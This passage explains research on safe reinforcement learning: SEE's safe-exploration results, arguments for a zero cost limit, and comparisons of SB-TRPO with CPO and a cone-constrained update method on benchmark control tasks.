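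| Task | Rounds until no change | Share of the largest possible zone |
|---|---|---|
| Double integrator (a cart moved by pushes) | 8 | 100% |
| Pendulum | 14 | 52% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 10 | 96% |

The results depend heavily on L. For the cart, the true rate of change is 1.73. SEE found the whole zone with L = 1.73 or 1.90, but with L = 2.00, a 16 per cent overestimate, it stopped exploring almost at once and found only about 1 per cent. Starting knowledge mattered as well. SEE found 0.04 per cent of the zone when Yang and colleagues removed the small region in which the cart's model was exact from the start.

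This version is too slow for larger problems because the step that shortens the lists takes time proportional to N³M³, where N is the number of state-action pairs and M is the length of the longest list. The cart has 6,355 pairs and up to 13 possible next states for each, so the worst case is about 560 trillion operations. Yang and colleagues suggest approximating the zone and the lists with neural networks, but they did not build that version. Their proofs would not apply to it directly, since a network could wrongly drop a dangerous next state from a list.

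### Should the budget be zero?

SEE's constraint does not allow even a small amount of harm, whereas the usual benchmarks do. The standard limit in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, is a cost of 25 per episode. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) accept a positive limit when cost represents something like battery use, but argue that the limit should be zero when it represents collisions with a person.

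They add that a positive limit mixes up the definition of the task with the tuning of the algorithm. The violation that learning seems to need differs widely between tasks. They put it at about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 on an easier one and well below 1 on tasks with a speed limit. If a designer picks the limit so that training works, the amount of harm treated as acceptable depends on the algorithm.

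A zero limit also settles the disputes about how to count violations. Costs are never negative, so a policy with an average cost of zero has, with probability one, no cost in any run. No episode can be below the budget, so safe episodes cannot offset unsafe ones, and the signed and positive violations are equal.

With a zero limit, every safe policy sits exactly on the limit, so ζ and τ − c0 are both zero, and the bounds that divide by them become infinite. In the multiplier method, the multiplier falls only when a policy is under budget, so with a zero limit it can only rise. Wagner and colleagues note that a small starting multiplier can then permit unsafe behaviour, while a large one can make the agent permanently too cautious.

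CPO has another problem when the cost limit is zero. When its policy is over the limit, it ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as it can. Suppose the parcel robot sometimes drives too fast in the lobby. CPO teaches it both to slow down there and to stop going there, and never raises the probability of entering the lobby again while some chance of speeding remains, so the robot ends up safe but earns little reward.

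SB-TRPO changes this update by requiring only a fixed share, 75 per cent in the main experiments, of the largest cost reduction that a small policy change could achieve. The rest of the update can go towards increasing reward. Suppose the best step for cost would lower cost by 2 and the best step for reward would raise cost by 1. The update must lower cost by 1.5, so it combines 5/6 of the cost step with 1/6 of the reward step, which gives −2 × 5/6 + 1 × 1/6 = −1.5.

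For problems with finitely many states and exact calculations, Wagner and colleagues proved that, in the limit of long training, the policy's cost converges to the lowest possible value and its reward to the highest achievable at that cost. They state that safe exploration is outside their scope and assume training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting.

In the experiments, each agent trained for 20 million steps, and the results cover the last 50 episodes. "Safe reward" counts the reward of any episode with a violation as zero.

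| Task | SB-TRPO, episodes without cost | SB-TRPO, safe reward | CPO, episodes without cost | CPO, safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99% | 7.5 | 99% | 0.96 |
| Point Push | 79% | 0.33 | 77% | −1.2 |
| Car Push | 71% | 0.38 | 93% | −1.3 |
| Point Goal | 68% | 1.6 | 86% | −1.3 |
| Car Goal | 66% | 1.4 | 82% | −0.73 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100% | 860 | 100% | 880 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 98% | 48 | 99% | −3.8 |

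SB-TRPO came close to zero cost on the circle and speed-limit tasks, but not on the others. On Car Goal, about one episode in three still had a violation, and the average cost over all episodes was 18, so the unsafe episodes averaged roughly 50. CPO had clearly more episodes without cost than SB-TRPO on three of the seven tasks, but its safe reward was negative on all three. In recordings of Car Goal, CPO's agents kept away from the area where the task takes place.

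On Car Circle, policies that had reached almost zero cost also sometimes became unsafe again for a while during training. Wagner and colleagues explain that this happens because the update does not depend on how close a safe policy is to becoming unsafe. On the goal and pushing tasks, the agent incurs a cost only when it touches a hazard, so it gets no signal from near misses. They recommend extra safeguards when deploying such a policy.

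Their comparison with a positive limit only partly supports a limit of zero. They raised the limit of several older methods from 0 to 15. On Swimmer Velocity, CPO's share of episodes without a violation fell from 99 per cent to 0.1 per cent, with no useful gain in reward. On Car Circle the share fell from 99 to 54 per cent, but the safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3. The higher limit therefore helped CPO learn that task, but no one would accept the increase in violations if they were collisions.

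When any violation is a catastrophe, zero violations is the right standard for judging a policy. Training toward that target does not by itself make an agent safe, and it removes the slack that most provably safe methods use to explore. SEE avoids this problem only because the designer supplies a safe starting zone and a reliable limit on how fast the environment changes.

Proofs about single updates have continued to improve. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) covers the case where the best direction for reward would increase the risk of future violations. Its method takes the reward direction and the risk-reducing direction, removes from each the part that works against the other, and uses a weighted sum of what is left. For example, a reward direction of (2, 0) and a risk-reducing direction of (−1, 1) become (1, 1) and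 (0, 1), which combine to about (0.41, 1). A small step in that direction increases reward and reduces risk.

They proved that every such update raises reward and lowers risk if the step is small enough and the gradients are exact. Under a further condition, the risk comes close to its lowest possible value after a limited number of updates. In a simulated emergency-braking task, the learned policy was safe from every state they checked, and its average result was within 1.05 per cent of the optimum. Violations can still occur while the risk is falling, and the proof assumes exact gradients, whereas a neural-network agent has to estimate them from samples.
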